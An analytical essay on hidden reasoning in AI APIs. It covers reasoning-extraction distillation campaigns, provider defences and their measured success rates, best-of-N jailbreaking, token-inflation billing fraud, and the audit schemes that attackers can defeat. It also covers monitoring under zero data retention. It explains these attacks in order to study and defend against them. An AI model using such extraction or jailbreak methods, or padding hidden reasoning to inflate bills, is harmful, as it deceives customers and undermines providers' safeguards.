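The commercial argument also justifies more secrecy than the safety argument, which covers only reasoning that teaches dangerous skills. Competitors may want any of a model's reasoning, including its reasoning about tax forms or poetry. In early 2025, Anthropic followed something close to the narrower safety argument by showing Claude's reasoning and encrypting only the passages that its safety systems had flagged.

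OpenAI argues against a narrower rule on the grounds that harmless work can teach harmful skills. Its customers use its models for ordinary programming and for defending their systems, and a student model trained on enough of that work might also become better at attacking systems. If so, a filter for dangerous topics would miss the problem. But OpenAI also hides a good deal of reasoning with no plausible connection to weapons or hacking, which this argument doesn't cover.

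### What OpenAI disclosed in September

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators extracted, or tried to extract, the models' reasoning through the way they used the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, entering a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It then found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped all of this activity by 28 July.

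The two-day peak comes to about four requests per user, fewer than many people send in a single chat. No account would have stood out by volume alone, so OpenAI had to find the connection between the accounts. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company responded by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts, tightening its sign-up checks and expanding its monitoring of related networks.

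The 16,000 requests were attempts, which OpenAI said were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the company did not disclose how often the attempts worked, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The figures therefore don't show how much was extracted.

OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one group. It attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, which leaves open whether Moonshot directed them. Some press reports were less careful. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* describes Moonshot itself as the party that manipulated OpenAI's models.

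OpenAI also cited no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution, and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Withholding it can be reasonable, since a company that explains how it recognised an operator helps that operator hide next time.

Anthropic has nevertheless been more open in a similar case. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, it said it had identified Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this either, but they at least know what kind of evidence Anthropic has. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts and had later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

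Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3, but the July campaign is an unlikely source. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign peaked, and earlier activity was light. Reasoning taken in late July could only have helped a later model. Earlier copying is possible, but the disclosure contains no sign of it.

### Anthropic's report and Moonshot's replies

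Earlier in September, Anthropic had made a more detailed accusation. It said that over ten days Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi but received Claude's answers, according to Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic also said that Moonshot had kept some of these conversations, recovered Claude's hidden reasoning and used the material to train a reasoning model.

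If Anthropic is right, Kimi's customers were also harmed, because their requests went to a foreign company with which they had no agreement and they paid Moonshot for answers from a competitor's model.

In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation. Brockman said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial concerned only one model and came before both September accusations, so it does not directly answer either. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment by the time his article appeared, on the day of OpenAI's disclosure.

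China's commerce ministry had also responded in July, after reports that the United States planned to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies. Raymond reports on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk that the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In September, US security agencies sided with the American companies in an advisory that named six Chinese firms. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies had documented attempts to extract reasoning.

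American opinion is divided too. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation as an important part of how open-source AI works and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta, like everyone else quoted here, has an interest in the matter.

Panfilov and his colleagues looked for signs of copying in the models themselves. They asked several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 90 questions and gave each model the opening words of a closed model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K3 often continued much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had. A model from DeepSeek and one from the American company Thinking Machines did not resemble Claude in this way.

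The researchers concluded that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", The Indian Express reports in *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. Models can also come to reason alike because, for example, they were trained on some of the same public text. But two models showed no resemblance, which makes a similarity shared by all reasoning models a less likely explanation.

The researchers could make this comparison only because Kimi's reasoning is public and they had recovered the American models' reasoning before the companies closed the gap that exposed it. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can now repeat the test on newer models. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, but it also means that the companies alleging copying hold most of the evidence for it.

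### One student with summaries, one with the exact reasoning

In November, OpenAI described an experiment that tested whether hiding reasoning is worthwhile when customers can already read summaries of it. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model on the teacher's work.

One copy learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and record of tool use, which are what customers normally see. The other received the teacher's exact reasoning. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and then a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them after each stage with different amounts of computation, up to about 520,000 tokens.

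日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browser components. SEC-bench Pro also tests security skills.

| Stage of training | Test | Token budget | Student with summaries | Student with exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | ExploitBench | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
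| After supervised fine-tuning | SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | ExploitBench | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better than the student with summaries. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, it did better only at the largest compute budget, while the student with summaries did better at smaller ones. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills. It is continuing the work with other students and training methods.

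Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) point out in *Compress-Distill* that long reasoning is costly to train on and encourages students to be wordy. This wordiness may explain the reversal, since a student trained on long reasoning can use up a small budget before it reaches an answer, while one trained on summaries gets there sooner.

Griot and colleagues took about 283,000 pieces of reasoning from each of two open models and had other models shorten them to 9–21% of their original length, which cut the training text to 12–30% of its original amount. A copier who has the original reasoning can shorten it the same way and choose what to keep, but one who has only a summary is limited to what the provider kept.

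On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, well above the 13.3% that the student trained on the exact reasoning had reached by imitation alone. A competitor that can do some reinforcement learning can therefore make large gains without stealing the hidden text, though having it would add roughly eight to ten percentage points at the largest budget.

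Whether those points matter depends on who uses the student. An attacker after a valuable target would pay for half a million tokens, so the largest budget best reflects the security risk. A company selling cheap answers to millions of people cares more about small budgets, where exact reasoning hurt performance. The experiment therefore supports OpenAI's safety argument better than its commercial one, though it tested only security skills, and the results might differ in mathematics or law.

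OpenAI's experiment also tested only half of the safety argument. It showed that skill can pass from teacher to student, but not whether the student would refuse to help a criminal, which depends on what its developer does next. OpenAI ran the experiment internally, on a single student model with two tests, and has an obvious interest in the result. But it published the reversal at small budgets, even though that weakens its case.

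### How well the defences hold

OpenAI has measured how often attackers can still extract the reasoning. It had six AI models attack its systems, showed them only what an outside customer could see, and let them adjust their approach as they went. Their attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

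These are large improvements, and the attackers' freedom to adapt makes the test fairly demanding. But OpenAI ran the test itself. Both the model and its safeguards also changed between the two measurements, so the figures don't separate their effects. OpenAI has started to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra as well.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, more than a month after it said it had stopped the July campaign, yet attackers initially still succeeded more than half the time in the company's own test. Banning the accounts had removed those operators but left some routes to the reasoning open. OpenAI later lowered the success rate with safeguards that include training the model to refuse, automatically checking requests and answers, and binding reasoning to its conversation.

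Anthropic announced similar measures in October and estimated that they had cut reasoning extraction through its own platform by 90% to 99%. In November, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company told the outlet 36Kr that useful data teams could once get in one attempt might now take ten. That fits the lower end of Anthropic's estimate, although he was speaking about American defences in general. Another person in the Chinese AI data business thought the effect on Chinese models could exceed that of the chip restrictions. Neither gave a name, but it would be odd for them to exaggerate how much their industry had depended on distillation.

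Defenses against extraction also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It acknowledges that it charges for blocked requests and that some developers have had to change their software. The Japanese report notes that OpenAI gave no figure for legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

### Whom the reasoning has to be hidden from

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding reasoning from customers. He argues that they pay for it and need it for traceability when a model works on long tasks by itself. He concedes that reasoning is not completely reliable, but says it is often the first sign that a process is going wrong. If nobody can read it, he warns, a faulty agent runs for longer, perhaps until it has destroyed something.

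The November safeguards took away nothing that honest customers could read, since OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning since o1. O'Shei's complaint is about that older policy, and it is a fair one. Developers used to watch Gemini's reasoning in AI Studio and stop the model when it misread the prompt, which is what he describes.

Customers can read all the reasoning from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss, and can trace a mistake back through it. These models don't refute the commercial argument for secrecy, because a company that gives away its model has little left to protect by hiding the reasoning. They do limit the safety argument, because anyone can collect reasoning from them without stealing it, as Griot and colleagues did with their 283,000 pieces from gpt-oss. Secrecy only keeps copiers from getting what open models can't already provide, so its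 value shrinks as open models improve.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes a compromise in which providers show customers a reworded version of the reasoning. The rewording would make the text less useful for training or plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that the owner could later detect in a student model trained on it. Earlier methods of making the text less useful for training also made the teacher model noticeably worse. Reworded reasoning might be enough for a developer fixing a bug, but an auditor would have the same difficulty as with a summary.

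The July campaign is a good argument against returning raw reasoning to everyone with an API key. OpenAI could not tell at sign-up which customers were collecting training data, and it took most of July to stop them. Those customers got access by hiding who they were, so the argument is weaker for a hospital that signs a contract or an institute that tests models for a government, since both identify themselves.

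The Frontier Model Forum says a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can obtain. An auditor who reads a few hundred passages on the provider's own computers takes away very little that could train a model. OpenAI's experiment measured what a student gains from large amounts of the teacher's exact reasoning, so it doesn't show how risky it would be to let an auditor read some of it.

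OpenAI's new usage rules, in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its models or their outputs to build a competing model. They also explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't train models themselves. The August researchers could compare summaries with the hidden text only because they had extracted that text. Anyone making such a comparison now would presumably need OpenAI's permission.

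## Paying for reasoning that nobody outside can count

Customers pay for hidden reasoning by the token, usually at the same rate as for visible answers. The only count they get comes from the provider, in the usage figures attached to each response, and they have no reasoning text to check it against.

Most of the output that a customer pays for can be hidden. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths problem for which OpenAI's o4-mini used 326 tokens for the answer and 2,624 for the reasoning, so the customer could not see 89% of the output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that four OpenAI models generated between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer.

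Sun and colleagues use the term token inflation for raising a bill through hidden tokens that don't improve the answer. In the simplest version, the provider reports more tokens than the model wrote. A more careful provider could pad the reasoning with low-effort filler, such as repeated steps or off-topic text, so that the extra tokens exist if anyone looks for them. It could also secretly tell the model to think in as many steps as possible. In that case the model writes every token on the bill, so even a perfect count would not expose the inflation. They describe these as risks and do not accuse any company of them.

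### A 30% overstatement on one o3 run

Wang and colleagues use a test of OpenAI's o3 model to show how much money is at stake. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 used 111 million tokens on 400 public puzzles, with six samples for each, at a retail cost of $66,772.

According to Wang and colleagues, more than 60% of that cost, or at least about $40,060, was for hidden reasoning. If the provider had overstated the hidden tokens by 30%, the customer would have paid about $12,000 extra.

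The dollar figures in this 2025 illustration are uncertain. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted a cost of $6,677 for the same run, a tenth of the later figure. The two costs work out at about $60 and $600 per million tokens, which were OpenAI's prices for o1 and o1-pro, so ARC Prize presumably estimated the first cost from o1's price and the second from o1-pro's. In 2025 OpenAI listed o3 at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the whole run would have cost at most $4,440 and the overstatement about $800.

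The proportions hold at any price. If hidden reasoning makes up 60% of a bill, overstating it by 30% adds 18% to the total.

### CoIn: auditing a count without reading the text

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a way to check the number of hidden tokens without the provider revealing its reasoning. The scheme needs a third-party auditor that both the provider and the customer trust.

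1. The provider splits the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It computes a fingerprint for every token from two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. One embedding describes the token and the other describes its whole block. The auditor chooses the software that computes them.
2. The provider hashes each fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains at the top. This structure is a Merkle tree. The provider sends the top hash to the auditor, and after that it can't change any fingerprint without also changing the top hash.
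3. A customer who suspects a bill asks for an audit and selects some of the blocks, 30% by default, and a tenth of the tokens in each.
4. The provider hands over the fingerprints of those tokens and the neighbouring hashes. The auditor uses them to recompute the top hash and compares it with the one it received earlier.
5. Two small neural networks then judge relevance. One scores whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other whether the block fits the answer.
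6. If the scores are too low, the audit moves on to more blocks. If it runs out of blocks without a pass, the auditor flags the response, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

Suppose a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider bills for 5,000. The customer might ask for token 4,700, so the provider needs a fingerprint for it in the tree and has to invent the extra 1,000 tokens in advance. The relevance scores are meant to catch these invented tokens. Checking one token takes only 13 neighbouring hashes, because a tree for 5,000 tokens has room for 8,192, or 2^13.

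Sun and colleagues report that CoIn's average detection rate is as high as 94.7% when there are three fake tokens for every real one, which makes the reasoning part of the bill four times what it should be. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, CoIn caught it 40.1% of the time. They argue that a provider has little reason to cheat on such a small scale. But the 30% overstatement in the o3 example is much closer to the 10% case than to the fourfold one, and a small percentage of a large company's revenue is a lot of money.

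Relevance is also an imperfect sign of honesty, because real reasoning contains false starts. The network that compares blocks with answers gave false alarms on about 12% of genuine blocks. A false alarm on a whole response can force an honest provider to disclose the text it wanted to protect.

The scheme requires the provider to build a tree for each response and cooperate with every audit. This takes little computation, but each audit reveals some of the hidden reasoning. For an honestly reported response, the auditor sees the embeddings of about 38% of the blocks and fewer than 4% of the tokens. When the researchers tried to rebuild the reasoning from this material, they recovered the gist but not the wording. The hashes alone would reveal practically nothing, and the leak comes from what the auditor needs to check relevance. An auditor that handled many responses could learn the gist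 of many of them, and a provider worried about distillation would have to trust it not to pass that on.

### PALACE: estimating the length from outside

Wang and colleagues, who include most of the CoIn team, also designed PALACE, which requires no cooperation during an audit. It is a small language model that reads a question and its answer and estimates how many reasoning tokens came between them. The auditor compares the estimate with the bill and flags large differences.

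The researchers trained PALACE on questions, reasoning and answers from DeepSeek's R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, whose reasoning is public. They trained separate modules for mathematics, programming, medicine and general questions, and a router that picks the module for each new question. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 33% of the true length.

| Type of question | Estimates within 33% of the true length | Error in the total over all questions |
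|---|---|---|
| General | 88% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 7% |
| Medicine | 60% | 17% |
| Programming | 58% | 8% |

These figures are for a version with 1.5 billion parameters. The totals are more accurate than the single estimates because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the method works better for a month of bills than for one response.

An auditor that allowed a 33% margin on each response would miss the 30% overstatement in the o3 example. A narrower margin would produce more false alarms, partly because the same model can reason at very different lengths about the same question.

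PALACE also depends on the provider to release a sample of its model's hidden reasoning for training before any audit begins. The sample could perhaps contain only the lengths, but the auditor would then have to trust them. The researchers did not test PALACE on a model whose reasoning is hidden, so its accuracy on GPT or Claude is unknown.

### When the audited company supplies the evidence

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) found that a dishonest provider could defeat CoIn, PALACE and a statistical test that looks for overcharging across many requests.

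| Audit | What the auditor relies on | Largest undetected inflation, on average | What an honest $100 charge becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Fingerprints that the provider submits | 1,469% | $1,569 |
| PALACE | Answers and training data from the provider | 247% | $347 |
| Statistical test | Counts that the provider reports, with the reasoning visible | 50.85% | $151 |

CoIn failed because text can be relevant to a question even if the model didn't write it while answering. A provider can reuse genuine reasoning, and it will look relevant each time. Wang and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that CoIn missed repeated fragments. PALACE's largest failure came from manipulated training data, but even without manipulation, rewriting the answers in a longer style raised its estimates by 30%.

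The statistical test shows that publishing the reasoning would not settle every dispute about a bill, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. The test therefore used the pattern of reported counts over many requests, and a provider could stay below its threshold by overstating some counts and slightly understating others. Readable text would still make it much harder for a provider to charge 15 times too much.

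Hoque and colleagues ran these attacks in their own experiments, which show that a provider could cheat this way but not that any provider has. One partial remedy they found was to have the auditor choose CoIn's scoring network only after the provider had submitted its fingerprints, which cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to 28% or less. But they conclude that such fixes only make cheating harder, because the evidence still comes from the company with a motive to cheat. They recommend tying the count to the computation itself.

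### Tying the count to the computation

One way to verify a token count is protected hardware that runs a program and signs a certificate of which code it ran. If such hardware counted the tokens of a visible answer and signed the total, the provider couldn't change the number. For hidden reasoning, the certificate also has to cover the model's own run, because otherwise the provider could feed filler to the counter and get a valid signed total.

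Proving every model run would take a lot of computation, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small random sample. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and attaches a commitment to its intermediate calculations to each response. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving a response, the auditor identifies itself and demands proof that the committed model produced that response.

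Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the audit detects only 1% of the cheating it examines. Each audited request has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing the provider. The chance that the provider escapes *n* audits is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 audits. Running 3,000 audits is very little work for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

In the prototype, each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary processing, but the routine record-keeping slowed the service by 1% or less. The researchers tested the method against providers that secretly used a cheaper model or less precise arithmetic. They did not test overstated token counts separately, and relied instead on a mathematical argument that adding imaginary tokens is equivalent to running a different model. IMMACULATE also needs the provider to change its service and answer the auditor's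 demands, so customers cannot use it to check a company that declines.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) covers the longer chain of calls and companies now behind many bills. A customer's agent may make calls the customer never sees, through a reseller that chooses which provider handles them. The reseller could bill for one call twice and leave out another, and every receipt would still be genuine.

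In the TokenProv system, the customer signs a policy that sets the permitted models and a spending limit. The agent software, the reseller and the provider then sign a record each time they pass a call on. The provider's receipt includes the number of hidden reasoning tokens and the price. An auditor matches accepted calls to receipts one to one, recalculates the charges and rejects the bill if anything is missing, duplicated or over the limit. It rejected all 1,600 attacks that the researchers tried with validly signed records.

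TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request across five models. That measurement used receipts that the provider only signs, which show who is responsible for a count but don't prove that it is correct. Proving the count requires protected hardware or a cryptographic proof, and the provider can postpone the cryptographic proof until someone asks for an audit. In a test with eight calls, postponing proofs of limited scope cut the customer's wait from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

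### Signs of trouble among resellers

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of commercial resellers that found bills deviating by up to 62.8% and some resellers silently swapping one model for another. The paper itself studies a kind of inflation in which the provider secretly makes the model more talkative, so the count is accurate but the customer pays for a longer answer.

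To detect stretched answers, the auditor asks the same question twice, adding a request for more detail the second time. An ordinary service then gives a noticeably longer answer, while a service that is already stretching its answers has less room to lengthen them. In laboratory tests with 20 questions per service, this method detected stretching well, and on average fewer than 2% of honest services triggered a false alarm.

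Chen and colleagues then ran the test on 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and it flagged seven. They say this does not prove deliberate manipulation. All seven were among the ten services offering GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, and none of the four offering GPT-4o mini was flagged, so the newer models may simply respond differently to a request for more detail. Running the test directly on OpenAI's service would help distinguish that explanation from manipulation. The test also assumes that the customer can see every billed token, so it can't check hidden reasoning.

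### An accidental check in August 2026

The August 2026 study that recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models also made a rare outside comparison between the reasoning customers were billed for and the reasoning text itself. The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems from Codeforces and recorded how many reasoning tokens the company reported. They then recovered the reasoning, sent it back to the same model as ordinary input, and recorded how many input tokens the company counted.

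*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that the median ratio of recovered to billed tokens was 1.00 at all three companies. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the billed length.

The researchers used these numbers to test their recovery method and assumed that the billed counts were exact, but the match is also some evidence about the bills. If a company had charged for 30% more reasoning than its model wrote, a complete recovery would have given a ratio of about 0.77. To reach 1.00, the recovery would have had to add just enough text to hide the overcharge, and it is hard to see why that would happen at three companies. The simplest explanation is that the recovery was nearly complete and the companies did not add a flat surcharge to these requests.

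The weakness is that the company's own counter produced both numbers, so a counter that overstated everything by 30% would also give a ratio of 1.00. Customers have a better chance of noticing this error, because it would also inflate the counts for prompts they write themselves, which they can count independently. The comparison would not detect filler in the reasoning, because the recovery would return the filler along with everything else.

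The study also tested only competition problems sent directly to the three companies. It did not cover resellers or long sessions with an agent. A company could in principle bill accurately for some customers or tasks and not others, although the study found no evidence that any of them did. Between 11% and 18% of the texts fell outside the 5% range, and the comparison can't show whether the recovery or the bill was wrong in those cases.

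The recovery method no longer works, but customers still have one rough check. The encrypted blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic grow with the reasoning, so a customer can compare the size of each block with the number of tokens billed for it. If the bill rose while the blocks stayed the same size, the customer would have reason to complain. But the provider produces both the blocks and the bill, so it could pad the blocks to match.

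## Zero data retention and safety monitoring without reading the data

Customers also want to hide text from providers. A hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions has to send patients' notes to another company's servers, where the model needs them in readable form. The hospital wants to know how long the company keeps the notes and which of the company's staff can read them.

### What providers keep

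OpenAI uses abuse monitoring logs to find customers who break its rules. By default, it keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect people or its services from harm. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The Responses API separately stores conversations so that developers can continue them later. A developer who turns that storage off can still have prompts and responses in the logs.

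Customers can apply for two stricter arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the logs but lets OpenAI keep storing conversations. Zero data retention keeps content out of the logs and also turns off that storage. OpenAI decides who qualifies, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow its rules.

Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement. At both companies, zero data retention excludes uploaded files and batch jobs, because those features have to store something to work. Anthropic still lets customers with zero data retention use such features, so a developer may upload a file without noticing that the arrangement doesn't cover it. OpenAI can also keep a prompt in an encrypted numerical form on its machines for up to 24 hours to reuse its earlier computation, and it writes a response to disk for about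 ten minutes if the customer runs the request in the background.

Both companies make exceptions for content that their software flags. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse and has staff review them, because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic's exception is much wider. If its safety systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever the contract says about retention.

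### The customer as the provider's storage

A provider can offer reasoning models under zero data retention by having the customer store the encrypted reasoning between requests. Suppose the hospital's model reads a patient's notes, identifies a possible interaction between two drugs, and queries the hospital's database for the doses. The server sends the encrypted reasoning to the hospital with the database call and keeps no copy. The hospital's software then sends the reasoning back with the doses.

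Between the two requests, only the hospital has the encrypted text, which it can't read without the provider's key. Someone who broke into the provider's storage or obtained its records by court order would find nothing about the patient. Anthropic handles compaction the same way, by returning the condensed conversation to the customer instead of storing it. OpenAI retains nothing from compaction if storage is off.

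The best privacy argument for encrypted state is that without it, a hospital would have to choose between a model that loses its reasoning at every database call and a provider that keeps patient data.

But the argument explains only why the reasoning travels through the customer. If the provider sent the reasoning as ordinary text, the hospital's software would store it and send it back as it does with the patient's notes, and the provider would still keep nothing. The hospital is already allowed to read the notes that the reasoning is about, so hiding the reasoning from the hospital does not protect the patient. The secrecy needs a separate reason, as it does for the instructions that Codex agents send each other.

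If someone steals the hospital's files, encryption keeps the reasoning unreadable, but the benefit is small because the same log contains the patient's notes in readable form. The hospital could protect both by encrypting the whole log with its own key, rather than relying on the provider's key, which may be the same for every customer.

### Why Anthropic began to keep prompts

A provider that stores nothing can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones. In June 2026, Anthropic decided this was no longer enough for its most capable models. From 9 June, customers could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only if they let Anthropic keep their prompts and the models' outputs for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

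According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic's safety systems flag something, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept. The rule also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models.

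One of Anthropic's reasons is best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a safeguard stops each variation 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Each attempt may look unremarkable on its own, but the attack is easy to detect when a monitor analyzes the attempts together.

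Other attacks involve requests that look harmless individually. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

The two companies therefore agree about the problem. A monitor can't detect a pattern over time unless something from the earlier requests is kept, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out in *OpenAI新增AI安全层* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. A count of refused requests would expose the 300 variations without keeping their text. But a person deciding whether the account belongs to a criminal or a security researcher will usually want to read the requests. Gogia thinks the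 companies differ mainly over who should hold that evidence.

In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic called its data retention requirement essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar policies. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

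On 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI previewed a system that would monitor customers without ending zero data retention, Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen passwords, and send any alerts straight to the customer, whose staff review them (Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). The system was in beta by late November, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026).

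Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The 30-day rule remains the default, but Anthropic exempted some customers within weeks of calling retention essential. It may have judged that a known customer such as a bank is a smaller risk than an anonymous account. Pressure from OpenAI probably mattered too.

Anthropic's new system also gives customers more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns that security teams at regulated firms will have to staff the alert queue. The design works well when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen a bank employee's password. It also helps a dishonest customer if alerts about its conduct go only to that customer. Anthropic would then have to rely on its real-time classifiers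 and its screening of eligible customers to catch the misuse.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI handles a dishonest customer differently, because its staff also receive a signal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. OpenAI began rolling it out in September and has published a white paper on it.

Customers with zero data retention keep the content in storage they control. OpenAI also announced an option in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both cases, OpenAI's automated systems read related interactions together and look for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and how severe it is, but not what anyone wrote. The customer gets the full alert.

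| Arrangement | Where the content is after the request | Who can read it there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's default for Fable 5 and its successors | Anthropic's or the cloud company's servers, for at least 30 days | Automated systems; approved reviewers in limited cases |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer's cloud account | The customer; Anthropic's automated systems |
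| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI's automated systems |

OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the customer, for instance by restricting its account. A customer that objects can investigate the alert using its own records and choose what to share with OpenAI in an appeal.

A firm that companies hire to test their security could set off a false alarm. One of its employees might ask about a flaw in a client's software on Monday and about getting past security tools on Thursday, which is the pattern Houze described. OpenAI's staff would see a severe alert about hacking but not the contract in which the client agreed to the test. The firm could clear itself only by giving up some privacy and showing OpenAI some of its client's confidential material, whereas a guilty customer could decline to share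 anything.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 1,000 organisations misuses the models, and the system flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 organisations, it would flag 90 that misuse the models and 999 that don't, so about 92% of the alerts would be wrong. OpenAI's announcement gave no error rates, and The Indian Express noted at the time that it included little detail on how the system would handle false positives.

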